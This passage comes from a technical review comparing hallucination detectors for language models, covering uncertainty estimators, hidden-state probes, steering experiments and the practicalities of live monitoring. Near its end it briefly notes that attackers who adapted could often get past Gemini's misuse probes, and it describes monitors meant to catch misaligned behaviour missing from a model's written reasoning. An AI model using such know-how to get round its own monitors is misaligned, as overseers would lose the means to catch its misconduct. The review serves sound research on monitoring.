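| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust distance | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

No method does well on every task. LUQ is among the best on short and long answers and among the worst on RAGTruth. The researchers measured how well rankings carry over using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Between tasks, with the model held fixed, τ averaged 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs kept their order. Between models on the same task, it ranged from 0.30 for nonexistent things to 0.71 for long answers. A developer can therefore learn little from results on one task about which estimator to use on another.

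On RAGTruth, counting the tokens in an answer detected hallucinations as well as the best estimator did. For the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count was close to useless (0.54 to 0.57). Sequence probability stayed informative within all five length groups for Mistral, but was near or below chance for both Llama models. On prompts about nonexistent things, the token count reached 0.87 for the larger Llama, presumably because refusals are short. It couldn't work on the long answers because nearly all of that model's answers stopped at the 256-token limit.

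Length may also explain why semantic entropy fell below chance on RAGTruth. Using the number of distinct meanings among the ten samples as the detector gave scores of 0.47 or 0.48 for every model, which suggests that almost every sample counted as a different meaning. This is likely when answers are hundreds of words long, because two such answers rarely imply each other completely. This study's version of semantic entropy weights each meaning by the probability of its answers. With ten separate meanings, the result depends only on how unequal those probabilities are, and they become more unequal as answers get longer. Long answers would then get low entropy while containing more hallucinations.

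Replacing the judge with Qwen2.5-72B barely changed the ranking of the estimators on the three HalluLens tasks (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.995). But the two judges agreed on only 72% of Mistral's long answers, so a stable ranking doesn't mean the labels are right.

### Where distance from a reference set ranks

Mahalanobis-type scores did worst overall. The plain and relative distances were among the five lowest-ranked estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and the robust distance was in 7. On short answers the distances were at chance, while sequence probability reached 0.71 and the best sampling methods 0.75. On the other three tasks the distances were almost always below chance.

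Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers need not look unusual, because they come from the same model as sound ones. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not 0.27. If its ranking were reversed, the distance would score 0.73, higher than any uncertainty estimator's average on RAGTruth.

Two features of the set-up could cause the reversal. First, the reference set apparently contained every training answer, including hallucinated ones, and 57% to 67% of each model's RAGTruth test answers were hallucinated. The centre of such a set lies nearer to the hallucinated answers. Second, the score averages the hidden states over all tokens. Averages over more tokens tend to lie closer to the centre, and the longer answers contained more hallucinations.

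The distances also seem to have been hard to estimate. One hybrid method averages the percentile ranks of an answer's perplexity and Mahalanobis distance relative to the training answers. Its AUROCs match those of perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks, so the distance seems to have added nothing. This would happen if every test answer lay farther from the centre than every training answer, since all would then get the same top percentile. That is likely when a covariance matrix for vectors with at least 4,096 entries is estimated from 1,000 examples. The study is therefore good evidence against using the distance in this form, but weak evidence against a distance built from correct answers only, which did better in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests.

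None of the 46 estimators is a probe trained on labelled answers, so the study doesn't cover the most successful hidden-state detectors.

### Output confidence against a trained probe

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared hidden states with output confidence as ways to detect wrong answers, using seven models and 500 TriviaQA questions. Each model answered by choosing the most likely token at each step, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly after minor clean-up. They compressed the hidden states to between 97 and 184 numbers and trained logistic regression at five positions, from just before the first token of the answer to four tokens later. They measured output confidence as the probability of the answer, adjusted for its length.

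| Model | Probe before the first token | Probe at its best position | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

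Confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though the probe's score was its best across several layers and positions. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the results table gives 0.101. The abstract's figure equals the gap for a probe at the last of the five positions, so it may come from a different version of the comparison.

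Roy and colleagues conclude that the advantage of probes is that they can flag a question before the model writes anything. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did better before the first token than four tokens later, with *p*-values of 0.012 and 0.038. The paper incorrectly states that the 0.012 result survives a correction for testing seven models, which would require the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

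The probe's timing advantage is also less distinctive than the paper suggests. After reading the question, a model computes probabilities for the first token of its answer before writing it. The entropy of those probabilities is available as early as the hidden state the probe uses, and for one-word answers it should contain much of the same information as the output confidence measured later. The study doesn't include this entropy as a baseline.

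### Steering along the probe's direction

If a probe's direction were part of what causes hallucination, pushing hidden states along it might correct some answers. Roy and colleagues took the difference between the average states of wrong and right answers and added it to the hidden state just before the answer. They tried three strengths in each direction, and none of the wrong answers became right in any model.

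The signal may therefore be correlational. The probe could, for example, be detecting difficult questions rather than anything that makes the model fail. But the experiment can't establish this, because a push at one layer and one position may be too weak or too crude, as the researchers acknowledge. A general push towards "correct" also can't supply a novelist's name that the model never learned.

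The absence of corrections is also suspicious. The researchers still report 0% when they repeat the test with random sampling, which should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by itself. In Akarlar's study, about one in ten reruns without intervention was correct on prompts where most runs failed. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer or whether it made right answers wrong, so the intervention or the scoring may be faulty. Lee and colleagues did change Qwen's performance on multiple-choice questions by steering along their mean-shift direction, though choosing between given answers is easier than recalling one.

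### Wrong answers that never vary

Semantic entropy gives ten identical wrong answers the lowest possible score. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how common such answers are and whether other methods catch them. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. As Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

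The researchers then built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with self-consistent errors and one with varying errors, and added equal numbers of correct answers. The datasets were TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and both datasets:

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
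| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. The researchers selected these errors for having an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so score higher. The new finding is that probes keep much of their accuracy on these errors. However, the probes had an advantage because their training errors were all self-consistent too. A probe in use would learn from a mixture of self-consistent and varying errors, and the varying ones are easier to recognise.

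The share of self-consistent errors in a test set can therefore change how far apart the methods score. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on varying errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones, while the probe scored 0.95 and 0.86. If the correct answers in the two sets are similar, a method's AUROC on a mixture is roughly the average of its two scores, weighted by each type's share of the errors. If 10% of the errors are self-consistent, semantic entropy would score 0.87 and the probe 0.94. At 50%, they would score 0.68 and 0.91.

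The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues had the second model read the question and the answer, trained another probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the results were:

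| Second model | Qwen2.5-7B's own states | Second model's states | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, the best combination gave no weight to the generating model's hidden states. Even a 3-billion-parameter reader scored within 0.02 of those hidden states. As in Gupta and Buscaldi's tests, most of what the probe detects seems to be available to any capable model that reads the text. A probe's advantage over semantic entropy is therefore not evidence that the generating model's hidden states hold information about its mistake that a reader couldn't get from the text.

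### Why the order changes between studies

Roy et al. and Tan et al. both tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA but reached opposite conclusions about whether a probe detects hallucinations better than answer probability does. Answer probability scored similarly in both studies, with 0.75 in Roy et al. and 0.71 on varying errors in Tan et al. The probe's scores differed far more. It scored 0.67 in Roy et al., but 0.95 on varying errors and 0.86 on self-consistent errors in Tan et al.

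Part of the difference probably comes from the token position used for the probes. Tan and colleagues used the last token of the finished answer, while Roy and colleagues stopped at the fifth position, which may fall before the end of an answer. The amount of training data may also contribute. Roy and colleagues used 500 questions and five-fold cross-validation, so they trained each probe on only about 400 answers. They repeated their analysis with 100 and 250 questions, but report only that the pattern over positions stayed the same, not whether AUROC was still rising with more questions. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes on RAGTruth improved markedly between 5,000 and 15,000 training answers, although other settings changed too.

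Answer length affects probability scores more than it affects probes. In a one-word answer, the only token that counts is the fact itself. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the length-adjusted score (the average negative log probability per token) rises from 0.105 to 2.303. In a 200-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.9, the same drop on one invented date raises the score only from 0.105 to 0.116. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that perplexity did best on TriviaQA and poorly on datasets with longer answers.

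The ranking of the same methods can also change with the task. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, a regression on hidden-state distances did much worse than answer probability on TriviaQA but better on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Changing only how answers are labeled can also reverse a ranking. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore beat semantic entropy on Mistral's answers when the labels were based on word overlap, but lost to it when a language model judged the meaning. Exact matching, which Roy and colleagues used, has a similar weakness because it counts correct answers as wrong when they are worded unexpectedly. Such answers may also have a low probability, which would make output confidence look better at detecting hallucinations than it is.

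### Cost, labels and access

A model needs one forward pass, a single run through all its layers, for each token it writes. Ten extra samples of a 100-token answer therefore take about 1,000 passes, although a computer can run the samples in parallel. Grouping the samples by meaning takes up to 90 comparisons, since ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions. Reading a finished answer takes much less computation, because one pass covers all its tokens.

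| Method | Extra work per answer | Training data | Access to the generating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | almost none | none | token probabilities |
| P(True) | one pass over question and answer | none | token probabilities |
| Claim-conditioned probability | comparisons of alternatives at each token | none | token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | about ten more answers, plus comparisons | none | text only, in its simplest version |
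| EigenScore | about ten more answers | none | hidden states |
| Semantic entropy probe | almost none | questions with ten sampled answers each | hidden states |
| Mahalanobis distance | almost none | reference answers, preferably checked | hidden states |
| Correctness probe | almost none | answers labelled right or wrong | hidden states |
| Probe on a second model | one pass of that model | answers labelled right or wrong | text only |

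Sampling extra answers doesn't always improve the ranking. In Agnimo and colleagues' study, CocoaMSP needed ten extra answers, but its scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with those from sequence probability, and both methods had an average AUROC of about 0.64 over the four tasks. Samples are more useful for short factual questions, where the methods based on agreement did best, and for commercial models that return only text.

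Even methods that need no training data need some labelled answers to set the warning threshold. A developer with the model's weights and a few thousand labelled answers can also combine token probabilities and hidden states, the two signals that require the least extra computation because the model already produces both. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on MMLU, combining answer probability with hidden-state distances worked far better than using either alone.

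## Running a monitor while the model writes

A live monitor can use only the tokens written so far, which rules out detectors that read an answer in both directions, such as GeoReason's student. Its operator also has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, whereas researchers scoring finished answers can choose it afterwards. Each alarm has to trigger an action, such as stopping the answer, retrieving a document or checking a claim, so every false alarm causes needless disruption.

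### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose 5% of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, and a monitor flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 40 of the 50 hallucinated responses and 95 of the 950 others, so only 40 of its 135 alarms (30%) are correct. If 30% of the responses contained hallucinations, the same monitor would have the same AUROC, but 240 of its 310 alarms (77%) would be correct.

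If 5% of responses are hallucinated and the monitor catches 80% of them, half its alarms will be right only if it flags no more than about 4% of sound responses. Raising the threshold flags fewer sound responses but also catches fewer hallucinated ones, so an operator needs to know how many more hallucinations the monitor would miss.

A single threshold can also work better in some parts of a response than in others. For example, Lu, Pan and colleagues' streaming detector missed a much larger share of the wrong steps early in Llama's solutions than late in them.

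### Checking every token

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 1% of sound tokens and the errors are independent, 87% of sound 200-token responses will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87). To reduce that to 10%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.05%, and even then 41% of sound 1,000-token responses would set off an alarm.

Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms cluster rather than occurring independently. If all 200 tokens crossed the threshold together, only 1% of sound responses would trigger a false alarm. The rate per token doesn't show where a real monitor's rate per response falls between 1% and 87%.

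To control how often the monitor flags sound responses, meaning those without hallucinations, the operator can calibrate it on whole responses. The operator collects sound responses, scores every token and keeps only the highest score from each response. With 1,000 such responses, a threshold between the 100th and 101st highest of these maxima flags 10% of them. It should also flag about 10% of new sound responses, regardless of how the scores within a response depend on one another, but only if the new responses come from the same source and have similar lengths. If users start asking for longer reports, the operator has to calibrate again.

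Smoothing the scores can also reduce false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a moving average in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the average to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, three such tokens in a row trigger the alarm but a single one does not. The alarm therefore comes two tokens late, and an error confined to one token, such as the last digits of a year, may go undetected.

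### Detecting invented names and dates

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to score each token of a long answer for whether it is part of an invented entity, such as a name, date or citation. An entity has a clear start and end, whereas a claim may not be clear until the sentence is finished.

To get labels, the researchers had five models write long answers about specialised topics, famous people, court cases and research papers. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages invention. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A true but obscure detail can therefore be labelled "hallucinated", so a probe trained on these labels may partly learn to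 detect obscurity.

A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe on each token's hidden state, at a layer 95% of the way through the model. The training labels cover whole entities, but only some of an entity's tokens may be wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore starts by penalising errors on every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside entities, and gradually shifts to penalising errors in the highest score within each entity. By the end, the probe has to give a high score to only one token in a hallucinated entity, but a low score to every token in a supported one.

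The other detector adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which inserts small trainable matrices into the layers below the probe. These matrices improve detection but also change the model that is writing. Without a limit on those changes, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for altering the model's output probabilities brought accuracy back to 71.2% and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004.

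For comparison, the researchers adapted semantic entropy to long answers. They cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them by meaning. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B's own answers, with AUROC in the first four columns of figures:

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | LoRA probe's recall at 10% false alarms |
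|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes score much higher than the other methods on long answers, including the medical ones, which were not in the training data. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five trials or in none. On that dataset, token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92) for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, each solution's score was its highest token score. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score and may also be wrong more often, so a baseline using only length would have been useful.

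Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Developers who want to monitor reports or medical advice will probably have to pay for labeled long answers, which are more expensive.

Probes also worked on text from other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their results on their own model's answers. This fits Gupta and Buscaldi's finding that another model reading the text can detect much of the same signal.

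Recall is the main weakness. On long answers, even the LoRA probe missed more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported ones. Because that 10% applies to each entity, an answer with 20 supported entities would set off at least one false alarm 88% of the time if false alarms were independent. The test also scored only the entities that Claude had marked, whereas a live monitor has to score every token and can raise false alarms on the rest of the text.

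Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. The probes also don't directly target false relationships between real entities, faulty reasoning, or statements that contradict a supplied document.

### Stopping the answer

The same study tested what happens when a monitor acts on its alarms. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and the system replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. The reported accuracies and attempt rates imply these numbers per 1,000 questions:

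| Model | Right answers, no monitor | Wrong answers, no monitor | Right answers, with monitor | Wrong answers, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%.

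About 80% of these alarms were right, mainly because the model was wrong so often. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time and the monitor stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers, 7% of its alarms would be right. Easier questions would probably cause fewer false alarms, and an operator could raise the threshold, so the share could be higher than 7%. The study doesn't compare the probe with a rule that stops when token entropy is high. Such a rule might do well here, since entropy was a strong baseline on the short answers of TriviaQA.

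### Retrieving or checking

A false alarm does less harm if it leads to extra work instead of a lost answer. Roy and colleagues suggest using a probe's score before the first token to decide whether to retrieve documents, so a false alarm would lead to one unnecessary search. They didn't test this, and they recommend combining the probe with output confidence.

Another option is a cascade, in which a cheap probe reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate checker. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probe has two thresholds. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system accepts a case that scores 0.1, blocks one that scores 0.95 and sends one that scores 0.5 to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the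 error bars were wide.

A cascade would help considerably in the earlier example with 135 alarms. Suppose a checker examines all of them, confirms 90% of the correct ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves 36 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 79% of the remaining alarms are correct, and the checker has read 13.5% of the responses. The system catches 72% of hallucinated responses instead of 80%. This calculation assumes that the checker is just as accurate on the cases the probe got wrong, which may be optimistic.

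*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends the same arrangement for finding conversations with serious consequences, even when the probe is less accurate than the language model behind it. The probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B once its training data included examples from the setting where it would run.

Hallucinations are harder to pass on to a checker than requests for an attack. A language model can often recognize such a request from the prompt alone, but checking a citation usually requires a search. The system also has to hold back the text during the search, or the user will read any invented citation before the check finishes.

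### Weak labels and the cost of each check

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained probes without human labels. Llama-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. Another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether the passage supported each answer, and its judgments were the training labels. The researchers also stored labels based on text matching and similarity to reference answers, but didn't use them to train the main probes.

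On 5,000 new answers, AUROC ranged from 0.74 for a small network that read one average of all the hidden states to 0.86 for a transformer that read every layer and token. These scores measure agreement with Mistral, so repeating Mistral's mistakes raises a probe's score. Answer length may also raise the scores. Each input has room for 96 tokens, with zeros after the end of a shorter answer, so length is easy to detect from the input. The study has no baseline that uses only length.

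Running a probe once took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.33 seconds. Checking a finished answer once therefore adds less than 0.2% to the generation time. Running the best probe, which took 4.0 milliseconds, after each of 96 tokens would add 0.39 seconds, or about 9%. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token.

Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test the probes on partial answers or use an alarm to change an answer. If a probe ran after the first 20 tokens, the remaining 76 positions in its input would contain zeros, so the partial answer would look like a finished answer of 20 tokens. A probe trained only on finished answers could easily misjudge the partial one.

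The software that serves a model to many users adds its own difficulties. An engine such as vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, and the row that holds a given user's hidden state can change at every step. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents an open-source tool that keeps track of these rows and passes the hidden states to a probe. The operator can run the probe in either of two ways:

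| | Inline | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Can the probe stop the answer? | yes | no |
| Does generation wait for it? | yes | no, by default |
| What if the probe is too slow? | the operator can set a time limit, after which the answer continues or stops | the tool discards some hidden states, by default the oldest |

In vLLM, waiting for one inline probe delays every request in the batch, and the model writes at least one more token after an alarm. To keep a flagged word from the user, an operator therefore has to delay the display slightly. Discarded hidden states particularly affect trajectory signals, because a detector that compares neighbouring tokens could register a gap as a sudden jump.

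A monitor can also read the wrong vector. For Llama models, vLLM returns the feed-forward update separately from the running total, so a simple script that takes the first output gets only the update. A probe trained on full hidden states would still produce scores, but they would mean little. Khatri's tool adds the two together. It makes live monitoring easier, but it comes without trained probes, so it provides no evidence that a hallucination monitor works.

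### Evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no public report of how well a hidden-state hallucination monitor works on live traffic. The closest evidence comes from monitors for misuse and misalignment.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The published tests cover only probes that read the user's prompt, not the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they changed how the probe combines token scores. One new design takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned features, so that a long prompt doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. They also needed varied training data, and attackers who adapted to the probes could still often get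 past them.

This deployment shows that a company can run probes at scale and low cost. It is little evidence of how accurately they detect hallucinations, because a harmful request is usually visible in the prompt, while an invented date can look exactly like a real one.

Anthropic also runs production monitors that draw on a model's internal activity. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such monitors built on tools that translate this activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The work is meant to catch misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and it is not evidence about detecting hallucinations.
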